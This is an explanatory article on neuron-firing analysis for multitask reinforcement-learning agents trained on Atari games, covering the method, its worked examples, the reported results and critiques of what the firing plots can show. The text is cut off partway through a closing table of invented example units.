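# Neuron-firing analysis: telling task-general from task-specific units in multitask reinforcement-learning networks

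## What is a multitask reinforcement-learning network, and why ask which units its tasks share?

Neuron-firing analysis records how often each unit in one layer of a neural network that has learned several tasks is active during each task, then sorts the units by the number of tasks in which they are active. A unit is one element of a layer, a number that the network recomputes at every moment from its inputs. Sharma, Hegde and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling* for networks that play Atari games, and Sharma, Jha and colleagues (2018) presented it again in the conference version of the paper. Each network played between six and 21 games. The researchers argued from the firing records that their best networks had learned features useful in many games, while a weaker network relied more on features tied to particular games.

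### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step t, the agent receives a state s_t (for an Atari game, the image on the screen), chooses an action a_t, such as moving left or shooting, and receives a reward r_t, a number that reflects the points it has just won. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims to maximize the return, R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, a sum of future rewards in which the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Sharma and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy.

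All the Atari agents learned with one algorithm, A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic, which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The actor is the policy. The critic is an estimate of V(s). After a short run of n steps the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic predicted, and the difference is the advantage:

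A = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(s_{t+n}) − V(s_t)

The update makes an action more probable in that state if its advantage is positive, meaning it turned out better than expected, and less probable if its advantage is negative. The same rewards also correct the critic. "Asynchronous" refers to the many copies of the agent that play at the same time and send their updates to one shared set of weights. A single agent's successive experiences are very similar, which tends to make training unstable. Parallel copies steady it because they are in different situations at any given moment. *Learning to Play* (2026) compares this effect to that of experience replay, an older remedy that stores past experience and trains on it again.

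Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. A multitask agent instead uses one network, with one set of weights, for a fixed group of games called its task set. Training switches between the games, usually at the end of an episode. In the Atari work, the baseline uniform-sampling agent picks its next game at random with equal probability, while the active-sampling agents train more on the games they are worst at.

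### The network

The screen image passes through three convolutional layers, each with 64 filters that scan for small visual patterns, and then through two fully connected layers of 256 units, where each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The next layer is a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, also of 256 units. It carries information from one time step to the next, so the agent can respond to motion and recent events as well as the current frame. The LSTM layer feeds a policy output, which assigns a probability to each of 18 actions, and a value output, which is a single number. All the games in the task set share every weight in the network, including those of both outputs. For task sets of up to 12 games, the network is no larger than one that plays a single game. For the set of 21, Sharma and colleagues roughly doubled the number of parameters.

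They also tried a separate policy output for each game, which did worse. They measured success by the clipped mean score, which is the agent's score in each game divided by a published target, capped at 1 and then averaged over the games. On three sets of six games, one of the active-sampling agents scored 0.799, 0.601 and 0.646 with a common output, compared with 0.771, 0.525 and 0.385 with separate outputs.

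Neuron-firing analysis concerns the LSTM layer, so the arithmetic of that layer matters. Each unit has a memory cell c, and three gates control it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current input and the layer's previous outputs. In the notation of *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), a tutorial, the memory and the output of a unit at step t are

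c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·c̃_t

h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate i_t sets how much of the new candidate value c̃_t enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives. The memory c has no fixed upper limit. With the forget and input gates both near 1, a candidate value of 0.8 that arrives five times in a row builds c up to about 4. The output h stays between −1 and 1, because tanh maps any number into that range and multiplying by a gate between 0 and 1 can only shrink the result. All units in the layer therefore have the same output scale, so a researcher can apply one activity threshold to all of them.

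A unit's output can be near zero because its memory is near zero, or because its output gate is nearly closed even though the memory is large. With c = 2, an output gate of 0.9 gives h ≈ 0.87, and a gate of 0.1 gives h ≈ 0.10. Dive into Deep Learning's *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)* describes how the cell keeps its content unchanged over many steps when the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0. A unit can therefore hold information for some time while its output stays near zero.

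### What the network has to work out for itself

The network receives no label that names the game. Policy distillation, an earlier approach in which one network learns to imitate several single-game experts, includes the game's identity in the input. The Atari agents had to work out which game they were playing from what they saw, and Sharma and colleagues add that the way a game behaves over time can also provide clues. They chose games that look different from one another because two games with the same appearance would have been extremely hard to tell apart. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent without task information as facing a partially observable problem, because the state lacks a fact relevant to choosing the right action and the agent must infer it from interaction.

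The policy and value outputs depend only on the 256 numbers in the LSTM layer, so if two games call for different behaviour, those numbers must differ between them. Any network that plays its whole task set well must therefore hold some information about game identity in that layer. This information could take several forms. A few units might be active in only one game and serve as a label. Or the identity might lie in a pattern across many units, each active in every game but at different strengths. It could also be a by-product of ordinary vision, since a unit that responds to an enemy found only in Seaquest identifies the game even though that is not its function. So even a network that shares nearly everything should show some differences between games, and finding a few task-specific units in it would not be surprising.

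### Sharing and dividing

A network can succeed at many tasks by learning features that serve several of them, such as a detector for moving objects that helps in any game with something to dodge. It can also divide into largely separate groups of units, with one group used for Space Invaders and another for Crazy Climber. If 256 LSTM units were divided evenly among six games, each game would have about 43. Sharma and colleagues note that an agent might do well through the "sheer representational power" of a deep network, by learning task-specific features without generalising across tasks. Their experiments on individual units were meant to rule this out.

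Scores can't show whether a network shares units across games or divides them between games, because both kinds of network could score the same in every game. Network size is weak evidence. The 21-game network has about twice the parameters of a single-game network, so an even split would leave each game with roughly a tenth of the parameters it would have had alone, which should favour sharing. But nobody knows in advance how many parameters a game needs. If a single-game network leaves most of its capacity unused, 21 small, separate groups of units might fit. Real networks may also fall between these extremes or mix them by layer, with shared visual filters in the early layers and separate groups of units in later ones.

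The difference matters first for transfer, meaning faster learning or better performance on a task because of training on other tasks. When two tasks depend on the same features, training on one can improve performance on the other, and the network may already have features that are useful for a new task. A network whose tasks share no units can't transfer learning this way. Only tests on other tasks can show whether shared units lead to transfer.

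When tasks share weights, training on one can also harm another. *T3S* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term destructive interference for cases in which joint training leaves a network worse off than separate training would. One explanation is that the tasks' gradients, the directions in which the weights should move to improve each task, conflict. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients for two tasks. A small step of size η along g₁ changes performance on the second task by approximately η(g₁·g₂). When the gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, this product is negative, so a step that improves the first task worsens performance on the second. If the tasks depend on entirely separate weights, the product is zero and neither task helps or harms the other. Shared weights therefore make both transfer and interference possible, and finding that tasks share units does not show which effect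 is stronger.

Sharing an output layer between tasks hurt performance in one set of experiments and helped in another. Yu and colleagues tested agents on ten robot-arm tasks with fixed goals. An agent with one common network succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 65% for a version with a separate output layer for each task. On the Atari games, separate outputs lowered the score. Sharma and colleagues defend the common output chiefly for tasks that have the same set of actions, but the robot tasks also have the same set of actions, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the games or the training method.

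Forgetting is a form of interference over time, in which training on one task overwrites weights that an earlier task needed. Separate units for each task would protect against it, and so would regular practice. Sharma and colleagues report that once their active-sampling agents played a game well, their performance did not decay. They attribute this stability to practice, because the agents train more often on a game when their score on it drops. The stability is not evidence for either shared or separate units, since practice would maintain performance in both cases.

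Anyone who wants to edit a trained network also needs to know which units its tasks share, in order to predict which tasks a change will affect. Altering or deleting a unit that serves only one game poses little risk to the others, but changing a unit that serves six games may affect all six.

Multitask agents of 2026 receive different inputs and training signals from the Atari agents. Obando-Ceron and colleagues train one shared actor-critic agent across ten domains, from locomotion to simple games, and give it an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes a written instruction for the task. Its internal features learn from reward and from predicting the next internal state, the next reward and the end of the episode. The agent matched or beat Newt, a recent system that learns a model of its environments and plans with it, and it transferred better to unseen tasks. Three years earlier, Yu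 and colleagues had partly divided their agent by task, using a second network that takes the task's identity and generates a mask to weaken or pass each shared feature. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) write that few people have directly examined the internal structure of multitask reinforcement-learning networks, and they do not cite the Atari firing analysis. In their network, which steers a simulated underwater vehicle toward different species, only about 1.5% of the weights in use were specific to one task, and about 85% of those linked the task label in the input to the first hidden layer. The Atari networks have no such label, so they have to learn to use the image itself to separate one game from another, somewhere between the first filters and the LSTM layer.

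## How is a unit's firing recorded and turned into a profile across tasks?

In firing analysis, researchers observe a trained network without changing it. Sharma and colleagues describe the method in one paragraph and demonstrate it on six games: Space Invaders, Seaquest, Crazy Climber, Demon Attack, Name This Game and Star Gunner.

### The procedure

1. Run the trained agent for 10 episodes on each task in the set.
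2. At every time step, log the output h_j of every unit j in the LSTM layer.
3. Mark unit j as firing at that step if |h_j| ≥ 0.3.
4. For each task i and unit j, compute the firing fraction f_ij, which is the number of steps at which the unit fires divided by the number of steps played in that task.
5. Say that unit j fires for task i if f_ij ≥ 0.01.
6. Count the tasks for which each unit fires.
7. Sort the units by this count, highest first. Order units that have the same count by the sum of their firing fractions over all tasks, Σ_i f_ij.

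A unit fires at a time step if its output is large enough, and it fires for a task if it does so in at least 1% of that task's steps. A unit's firing profile lists the fraction of steps in which it fires, f_ij, for each task.

In pseudocode:

```
for each task i:
    steps = 0
    fired[j] = 0 for every unit j
    for each of 10 episodes:
        until the episode ends:
            h = outputs of the LSTM layer
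            steps = steps + 1
            for each unit j:
                if |h[j]| >= 0.3: fired[j] = fired[j] + 1
            choose an action and play it
    for each unit j:
        f[i,j] = fired[j] / steps

for each unit j:
    count[j] = number of tasks i with f[i,j] >= 0.01
    total[j] = sum of f[i,j] over all tasks i

order = units sorted by count, then by total, largest first
```

Sharma and colleagues put the average episode in their six-game sets at around 1,000 steps, so ten episodes of each game yield about 60,000 steps. With 256 units, that makes about 15 million outputs. Step 4 reduces these to 1,536 fractions, and step 6 reduces the fractions to 256 whole numbers between 0 and 6.

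Every game gets the same number of episodes, even if the agent trained on some games far more than others. Episodes differ in length, but each fraction is computed over its own game's steps, so long games don't count more in the sum than short ones.

The published description leaves open a few details that anyone repeating the analysis has to settle. The pseudocode pools the steps of all ten episodes, but computing a fraction for each episode and averaging the ten can give a different result. For example, with only two episodes, suppose a unit never fires in one of 500 steps and fires 24 times in one of 1,500 steps. Pooling gives 24/2,000, or 1.2%, so the unit counts as firing for the task. Averaging gives (0% + 1.6%)/2, or 0.8%, so it doesn't. The description also doesn't specify whether the agent draws its actions at random from the policy or always takes the most probable one, which affects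 the situations it meets and therefore which units fire. The direction of the second sort is also unspecified, and the pseudocode puts larger sums first.

The analyst must also choose which saved copy of the network to analyse. Sharma and Ravindran (2017), in *Online Multi-Task Learning Using Active Sampling*, an earlier version of the same work, saved the network every 3 million steps of a 300-million-step training run and tested each copy for five episodes on each game. They then picked the best copy separately for each performance measure. The copy with the highest clipped mean score may differ from the copy that does best on a measure that penalises very low scores more heavily, and the two could have different firing profiles.

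### The two thresholds

The 0.3 threshold applies to the absolute value of the output, so −0.5 counts as firing just as 0.5 does. This makes sense because the sign of an LSTM unit's output is arbitrary. Changing the sign of both the output and every weight that multiplies it would leave the network's behavior unchanged.

A unit can fire with a memory of about 0.31 if its output gate is fully open, but it cannot fire if the gate is below 0.3, however large its memory. Sharma and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.3 rather than, say, 0.2 or 0.5.

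They set the cut-off at 1% because there could be important units that detect rare events. For example, a unit might respond only when the submarine in Seaquest is running out of oxygen. It would be silent for most of the game but still matter a good deal to the score. With a 50% cut-off, the analysis would treat this unit as playing no part in Seaquest.

In a game with episodes of 1,000 steps, 1% amounts to 100 firing steps over the whole test. Because steps are pooled across episodes, it doesn't matter whether the unit fires for ten steps in every episode or for 100 steps in a single episode. With such a low threshold, a unit can count as firing for all six games while being far more active in one of them, so the number of games needs to be read together with the fractions.

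### A worked example

Suppose a network with four units performs three tasks, each lasting four steps. The numbers below are invented. Bold marks the outputs that count as firing.

| Task | Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | **−0.62** | 0.28 |
| 1 | 2 | **0.35** | −0.11 | **−0.48** | 0.22 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.20 | 0.16 | **0.55** | 0.27 |
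| 2 | 1 | **−0.31** | **0.81** | **0.44** | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | **0.77** | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.15 | **0.90** | **−0.37** | 0.24 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.19 | **0.68** | −0.12 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | **0.71** | 0.23 |
| 3 | 2 | **0.33** | −0.09 | **0.66** | 0.28 |
| 3 | 3 | **0.42** | 0.14 | **0.58** | 0.20 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.17 | 0.03 | **0.30** | 0.25 |

Unit 3 fires at three of the four steps in task 1, so its firing fraction there is 3/4 = 0.75. The same arithmetic for every unit and task gives the profiles:

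| Unit | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Tasks it fires for | Sum of fractions | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3 | 2.25 | 1st |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.00 | 2nd |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 3rd |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4th |

Units 3 and 1 both fire for all three tasks, and unit 3 ranks higher because its sum is larger. Unit 1 ranks above unit 2, which has the same sum but fires for fewer tasks.

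With only four steps per task, firing at a single step already gives 25%, so the 1% cut-off has no effect. If task 1 instead lasted 10,000 steps and unit 1 fired at 60 of them, its fraction would be 0.006, below the cut-off, and its count would fall from 3 to 2. The 0.006 would still be added to the sum, which covers all tasks, including those below the cut-off.

### Reading the plot

Sharma and colleagues plot the sorted units along the horizontal axis and each unit's firing fractions, one per game, above it. A stepped line shows how many games each unit fires for, falling from six on the left to zero on the right.

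The width of each step is the number of units that fire for that many tasks. If the line stayed at six up to position 100 and dropped below three at position 180, then 100 of the 256 units would fire for all six games and 180 would fire for at least three. In the worked example, the line's values would be 3, 3, 1, 0, with a drop from three to one because no unit fires for exactly two tasks.

The fractions show how much each unit fires and for which games, which the line leaves out. Within one step, the units on the left fire more in total than those on the right. Two units on the same step may also fire for different games. For example, one unit with a count of two might fire for Seaquest and Star Gunner, and its neighbour for Crazy Climber and Demon Attack. Sharma and colleagues describe the units towards the right as task-specific, but this fits only those that fire for one or a few games.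 Units at the far right, where the line is at zero, fire for none.

A unit's position on the axis is only its rank, so unit 40 in one agent's plot has no connection with unit 40 in another's. Agents have to be compared by the shape of the line and the heights of the fractions. Comparing task sets of different sizes also needs care, since the line starts at a different height for each. For their larger sets, Sharma and colleagues look at whether units fire in at least half of the games.

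Units can fire for many of the games by chance. If each unit had an even chance of firing for each of six games, independently of the other games, its probability of firing for at least three would be 42/64, or about 66%. We would then expect 168 of the 256 units to do so. A plot in which most units fire for at least half the games therefore does not by itself show that the network has organised its units around what the games have in common. Comparing two agents on the same games is more informative, and Sharma and colleagues mainly use the plots this way.

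### What the firing marks discard

Converting each output to a yes or no throws away its size. Unit 4 in the worked example never fires, although its output stays between 0.20 and 0.29 throughout. *STAIRS-Former* (2026), a paper on networks that control several agents across many tasks, uses a relative scale instead. Its score for a unit is the unit's average absolute output divided by the average for the whole layer:

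s_j = mean|h_j| / (average of mean|h_k| over all units k in the layer)

A unit counts as dormant if its score is 0.05 or less. The four units in the example have scores of about 0.66, 1.06, 1.45 and 0.83, so none is dormant. Unit 4 has a higher score than unit 1, even though unit 1 fires for every task. The score is meant to find unused capacity. Because it averages over all the data together, it cannot distinguish a unit that is active in one task from a unit that is moderately active in all of them.

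The firing fraction also discards timing. A unit that fires at every tenth step and one that fires at every step of the first tenth of the game, then stops, both have a fraction of 0.1. For some tasks, the order of events is the main interest. In *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), an agent had to time its deliveries of soup, in one version while also handling a second task. The researchers kept the LSTM outputs as continuous values over the first 100 steps and looked for the combinations of units that varied most. They found oscillations that restarted after each delivery, which firing fractions could not have shown.

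### Activity and responsibility

Sharma and colleagues define a task-agnostic unit as one that is "equally responsible for the performance on many of the tasks". This is a causal definition, because it concerns how much the score in a game depends on the unit. But the procedure doesn't use scores or test what happens when a unit is altered. In the worked example, the tables alone determine the order of the four units, and they contain no information about how well the agent played.

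A unit's influence depends on the weights that lead out of it as well as on its output. The policy output computes a score for each action a,

z_a = b_a + Σ_j w_aj·h_j

where w_aj is the weight from unit j to that action and b_a is a constant, and then converts the 18 scores into probabilities. A unit with an output of 0.9 and a weight of 0.01 adds 0.009 to the score. It fires, and it has almost no direct effect on that action. A unit with an output of 0.2 and a weight of 3 adds 0.6 without firing. Only differences between the scores matter, so a unit that adds the same amount to all 18 has no direct effect on the agent's choice, however often it fires.

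The trained agent does not use its value output to choose actions. A unit that helps predict future reward in all six games could fire constantly in each. If its weights to the policy were close to zero and it had little influence on other units through the layer's memory, removing it would barely change the agent's score in any game. The firing profile would still rank it among the most general units in the network, even though it would not be task-agnostic in any useful sense by the paper's definition.

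The count in step 6 also doesn't support the word "equally", because it treats a unit that fires in 1% of a game's steps the same as one that fires in all of them. A researcher could instead measure how evenly the fractions are spread across games, but even a perfectly even profile would describe only the unit's activity. Testing whether the unit is responsible for performance requires intervening on it and measuring the scores, as Sharma and colleagues do in their turn-off analysis.

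## What did the experiments on Atari agents find?

In 2017 Sharma and colleagues set out to train one network on many Atari games without first training an expert on each. A simple multitask version of A3C had performed poorly, and they suspected the cause was how it divided its training among the games. They built agents that trained more on the games with the lowest scores, without changing the network or the learning algorithm. They then used firing analysis to explain why the new agents scored better.

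### How each agent chose its next game

The uniform-sampling agent, BA3C, chooses its next game at random after each episode, with an equal chance for every game. Games with longer episodes therefore get more training time. If one of six games has episodes of 5,000 steps and the other five have episodes of 1,000, the long game takes up half of all training.

The first active-sampling agent is A5C, short for adaptive active-sampling A3C. For each game i, it averages its last 10 training scores to get a_i and computes how far this average falls short of a target score ta_i:

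m_i = (ta_i − a_i) / ta_i

A score of zero gives a shortfall of 1, and a score equal to the target gives 0. After each episode, A5C picks game i with probability

p_i = exp(m_i/τ) / Σ_k exp(m_k/τ)

where the sum runs over all the games in the set. This is a softmax rule, which converts any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the rule favours the worst games. Sharma and colleagues tried four temperatures and chose 0.05, which makes the preference very strong. Suppose an agent falls short of its targets by 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 0% in six games. The worst game then has an 86% chance of coming next and the second worst has 12%. The third has less than 2%, and the other three share about a quarter of one percent. As practice improves the worst game, its probability falls and another game takes over. For the first 4 million steps A5C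 chooses uniformly, so that it has scores for every game before the rule takes effect.

UA4C treats the choice of game as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which it must learn which options give the most reward while choosing among them. Its reward for choosing a game is the shortfall in the episode just played, so the games the agent plays worst give the most reward. It picks the game with the highest sum of recent average reward and a bonus for rarely chosen games. In EA4C, a second LSTM network learns to choose the games through reinforcement learning. Its reward combines the shortfall in the chosen game with the agent's average performance on its three worst games, which allows it to learn an order of practice whose benefits come later.

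### Task sets and scores

The study used seven task sets, MT1 to MT7. Each agent trained for 50 million steps per game, or 300 million steps for a set of six games and 1.05 billion for the set of 21. The target scores came from single-game agents in an earlier study, which had trained for twice as many steps per game.

The researchers demonstrated firing analysis on MT1, a set of six games that look different but have a good deal in common. Space Invaders, Seaquest, Demon Attack and Star Gunner all involve shooting at moving enemies, and both Seaquest and Name This Game require the player to watch an oxygen supply. In the 2017 preprint, Sharma and colleagues described the 21 games of MT7, which include these six, as "visually different, difficult & unrelated", but they dropped "unrelated" from the conference version.

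The sets also overlap, and their 71 places hold only 30 different games. MT5 includes all six games of MT1, and MT7 includes all 12 games of MT5. Sharma and colleagues tuned their settings on MT1, so only MT2, MT3 and MT6 contain no games used for tuning.

The table gives the clipped mean score of each agent.

| Task set | Games | Training steps (millions) | A5C | UA4C | EA4C | Uniform sampling |
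|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT1 | 6 | 300 | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.316 |
| MT2 | 6 | 300 | 0.601 | 0.506 | 0.585 | 0.398 |
| MT3 | 6 | 300 | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.591 | 0.337 |
| MT4 | 8 | 400 | 0.915 | 0.938 | 0.963 | 0.295 |
| MT5 | 12 | 600 | 0.650 | 0.673 | 0.587 | 0.260 |
| MT6 | 12 | 600 | 0.741 | 0.756 | 0.730 | 0.286 |
| MT7 | 21 | 1,050 | 0.607 | 0.375 | 0.648 | 0.308 |

Every active-sampling agent beat the uniform-sampling agent on every set. Sharma and colleagues write that their agents more than doubled its performance. All three did so on MT1, MT4, MT5 and MT6, but on each of the other sets at least one did not. On MT7, EA4C scored slightly more than twice as much as the uniform-sampling agent, A5C slightly less than twice as much, and UA4C only about 22% more. Sharma and colleagues suggest that EA4C did best on MT7 because its learned rule is less rigid than the other two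 agents' rules. That does not explain why A5C, whose rule is fixed, scored close to EA4C while UA4C scored far lower.

Capping each game's score at its target changes the MT4 results a lot. Without the cap, the uniform-sampling agent has the highest mean, at 132, compared with 38 for UA4C, 36 for EA4C and 3.5 for A5C. The reason is the driving game Enduro, where the target was only 0.77 points. The uniform-sampling agent trained on Enduro a great deal, and scoring about a thousand times the target in one game is enough to produce such a mean.

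The active-sampling agents had an advantage because they divided their practice according to the same targets that the clipped mean uses. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a version of UA4C that isn't given these targets and sets its own. It starts with a target of 1 point in every game and doubles a game's target each time it reaches that target. This version failed to learn two of the six games in MT1 but scored 0.661, still twice the uniform-sampling agent's score, so knowing the targets explains only part of the improvement.

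### What the firing plots show

Sharma and colleagues ran the firing analysis on all seven task sets. They report that on MT1, a large fraction of the units in the active-sampling agents fire for a large subset of the games. They also report that across all the sets, A5C, UA4C and EA4C have a large fraction of units that fire much of the time in at least half the tasks, while the uniform-sampling agent has a "relatively higher fraction of task-specific neurons".

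These findings are verbal descriptions of plots. The paper doesn't report unit counts, confidence intervals or results from repeated training runs. A "relatively higher fraction" could mean a rise from 10% of units to 15% or to 60%, which would have very different implications for how the networks work.

Each of the seven task sets required newly trained networks, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. If random variation between runs were the only cause, and either agent were equally likely to have more task-specific units, the probability of the uniform-sampling agent having more in all seven sets would be 1/128. But the paper describes the seven sets together and does not report how large the difference was in each.

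Sharma and colleagues infer from these plots and their turn-off analysis that active sampling produced features useful across games, and that these features led to the better scores. The firing comparison does not support this inference, because the agents differed in more than how they chose games, and because factors other than sharing can change how many games a unit fires in.

### Skill as an alternative explanation

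An agent that plays well survives longer and reaches parts of a game that a weak agent never sees. Suppose two networks contain an identical unit that responds to an enemy in the later waves of Demon Attack. The weaker agent always loses in the first wave, so its unit never fires in that game. The stronger agent spends 70% of its steps in later waves, and its unit fires in a tenth of those steps, for a firing fraction of 7%. As a result, only the stronger agent's unit counts as firing for Demon Attack. Over many units and games, this effect would make the stronger agent's network look more general.

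Longer episodes can also have the opposite effect. A unit that fires only in the first 20 steps has a firing fraction of 10% in a 200-step episode but 0.4% in a 5,000-step episode, which is below the cut-off. Overall, the bias probably favours the stronger agent, because most of a game's content appears after its opening, but nobody has measured the bias.

Two fairly simple methods would control for skill. One is to record the screens from a set of episodes and feed the same recordings to every network, so that differences in firing can't come from different inputs. The recordings should include both weak and strong play, since screens from late in a game would be unfamiliar to a network that had never got that far. The other is to analyse A5C early in training, when its clipped mean was still about 0.316, and compare it with the fully trained uniform-sampling agent. If the early A5C network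 already had fewer task-specific units, overall skill would not explain the difference.

Another active-sampling agent in the study, FA4C, could help show whether units fire in many games because the agent is skilled or because it was trained with active sampling. FA4C works like EA4C but chooses a new game every 20 steps instead of after each episode. It scored 0.795 on MT1 but only 0.128 on MT5, where the uniform-sampling agent scored 0.260. If most of its units on MT5 fired in many games, as the better agents' units reportedly do, broad firing would not require skill. If its firing resembled that of the uniform-sampling agent, skill would become a more likely explanation than active sampling. Sharma and colleagues name only A5C, UA4C and EA4C in their summary of the firing results.

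UA4C on MT7 is a similar but less extreme case, as it scored 0.375, not far above the uniform-sampling agent's 0.308. The summary lists UA4C among the agents with widely firing units and mentions no exception for MT7. If that is accurate, a network can have many such units and still play most of its games badly.

### The game that the baseline failed to learn

According to the caption to the turn-off results, the uniform-sampling agent scored 0 on one of the games in MT1. This conflicts with the geometric mean of 0.151 reported for the agent's capped score ratios on MT1, because a single zero would make that mean zero. The two results may come from different test episodes, or there may be a mistake in the tables. The tables also list a geometric mean of 0.870 and an arithmetic mean of 0.741 for A5C on MT6, but a geometric mean can never be larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers.

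In either case the agent had barely learned at least one game. The harmonic mean, which is the number of games divided by the sum of the inverse ratios, was 0.060 on MT1, so the six inverse ratios add up to about 100. Since each is at least 1, the agent's worst score was between 1% and 6% of the target. For A5C the harmonic mean was 0.678, so by the same reasoning its worst score was at least 26% of the target.

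The uniform-sampling agent may have had fewer widely shared units simply because it had learned fewer games. A network that has not learned a game has no useful features for that game to share with the others, although its units can still fire in that game, because firing only requires a large enough output in response to the screen. Comparing the agents only on games where they score similarly would show whether their units also differ when both have learned the task.

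### Differences in training and inactive units

The agents also trained with different entropy coefficients. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

With 18 actions, the policy's entropy H(π) ranges from 0, when the agent always takes the same action in a given state, to about 2.89, when all actions are equally likely. During training, A3C adds β·H(π) to its objective to discourage the agent from settling on one action too early. Sharma and colleagues tuned β separately for the two kinds of agent, choosing 0.02 for active sampling and 0.01 for uniform sampling.

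Tuning β separately gives each agent a setting that suits it, which makes the comparison of game scores fairer but the comparison of units harder to interpret. A higher β leads to more varied actions and so to more varied screens, which could make more units fire. It also favours smaller differences between the scores of the 18 actions. A network can achieve this by reducing its LSTM outputs, which would make fewer units fire. Running the firing analysis on a uniform-sampling agent trained with β = 0.02 would remove the difference in β.

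The agents may also differ in how many inactive units they have. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the number of inactive units grows during training across a variety of algorithms and environments, and that this reduces what the network can express. If the uniform-sampling agent had more inactive units, its stepped line in the firing plot would drop to zero earlier, and a smaller share of its units would fire in at least half the games. This could happen without any increase in units devoted to one or two games. Counting separately the units that fire in no games, one game, two games and so on would distinguish the two cases.

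The scores are therefore better evidence than the firing plots. They show that giving weak games more practice produces better multitask agents, an effect that went in the same direction in all 21 comparisons. The plots suggest that these agents also have units that fire across more games, but they don't establish whether sharing units caused the higher scores, higher skill caused the broader firing, or active sampling produced both independently.

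### Publication, reuse and replication

The work appeared in three versions. The first was a workshop paper by Sharma and Ravindran at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Its abstract covers the training method but not an analysis of individual units. The longer 2017 preprint had four authors and included the firing analysis. The final version was a poster at ICLR 2018 in Vancouver, one of 314 posters accepted from 1,013 submissions, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 statistics*.

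The conference version has the same scores as the preprint and almost the same text on firing. Sharma and colleagues added a section on forgetting and moved the agent without given targets from an appendix to the main text, with results on three more task sets. On MT4, their agents scored between 0.915 and 0.963, compared with 0.79 for Actor-Mimic, an earlier method that trains one network to imitate single-game experts. The preprint called this comparison unfair because the two methods use different learning algorithms, but the conference version leaves out that warning. The conference version still does not include counts of units or repeated runs.

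No independent group appears to have replicated the firing analysis. The only clear reuse is a student project at IIT Madras, where the original work was done. In *Memory-Based Multi-Tasking Agent*, Meghanath and Ramnath, supervised by Ravindran, used the original study's A5C code and firing-plot function. They gave the agent three LSTM memory modules instead of one, trained it on MT1, and plotted the firing of each module and of their combined output.

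The three modules had different firing patterns. More units fired in the combined output than in any single module, and they fired at higher rates. In one version of the agent, a large fraction of the combined units fired in all or most of the games, which Meghanath and Ramnath took to confirm that the modules had learned a common representation. That version had trained for only 27 million steps, less than a tenth of the 300 million in the original study, so units can fire across most of a task set long before an agent has finished learning it.

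The way the agent combines its modules could also have produced this result. Each combined unit is a weighted average of three LSTM outputs. Suppose one module's unit outputs 0.96 in Seaquest and 0 in every other game, while the matching unit in another module outputs 0.96 in Star Gunner and 0 elsewhere. With equal weights, the combined unit reaches 0.32 in both games and counts as firing for both, although each of those two units responds to only one game. The combined units could therefore fire in many games even if the modules specialize in different ones.

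The closest independent study used a different network and a different kind of task. AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger (2021) examined an agent that learns to learn new versions of a visual task, using an LSTM layer that can restore its earlier memories. They found two classes of units in that layer, one encoding knowledge shared across tasks and the other carrying information about the current episode's task. This supports the idea that a recurrent agent can have both shared and task-specific units. It does not show whether practising weak games more often shifts the balance towards shared units, because all the tasks were variants of one experiment and the study did not compare ways of choosing between them.

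## Which units does the firing profile misclassify?

Nobody knows what each unit in the Atari networks does, so nobody can check whether its firing profile gives the right impression. Invented units make the check possible, because we decide in advance what each one does. Suppose a network plays the six games of MT1 and its LSTM layer contains these units:

1. A unit whose output is 0.5 at every step of every game.
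2. A unit whose output is +0.8 throughout Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber, and −0.8 throughout Demon Attack, Name This Game and Star Gunner.
3. A unit whose output is 0.25 at every step, with large weights to the policy output.
4. A unit that fires on 0.8% of steps in five games and 1.2% in Star Gunner.
5. A unit that fires on 30% of steps in every game, for a different reason in each: low oxygen in Seaquest, an open window in Crazy Climber, and so on.
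6. A unit that fires on 30% of steps in every game, always because a threat is approaching.

When units 4, 5 and 6 fire, their output is 0.9, and otherwise it is 0. The standard thresholds give these results:

| Unit | Firing fractions | Games it fires for | Sum of fractions | Apparent type | What it really does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 in all six | 6 | 6.00 | Task-general | Carries no information |
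| 2 | 1.00 in all six | 6 | 6.00 | Task-general | Signals which group of games is on |
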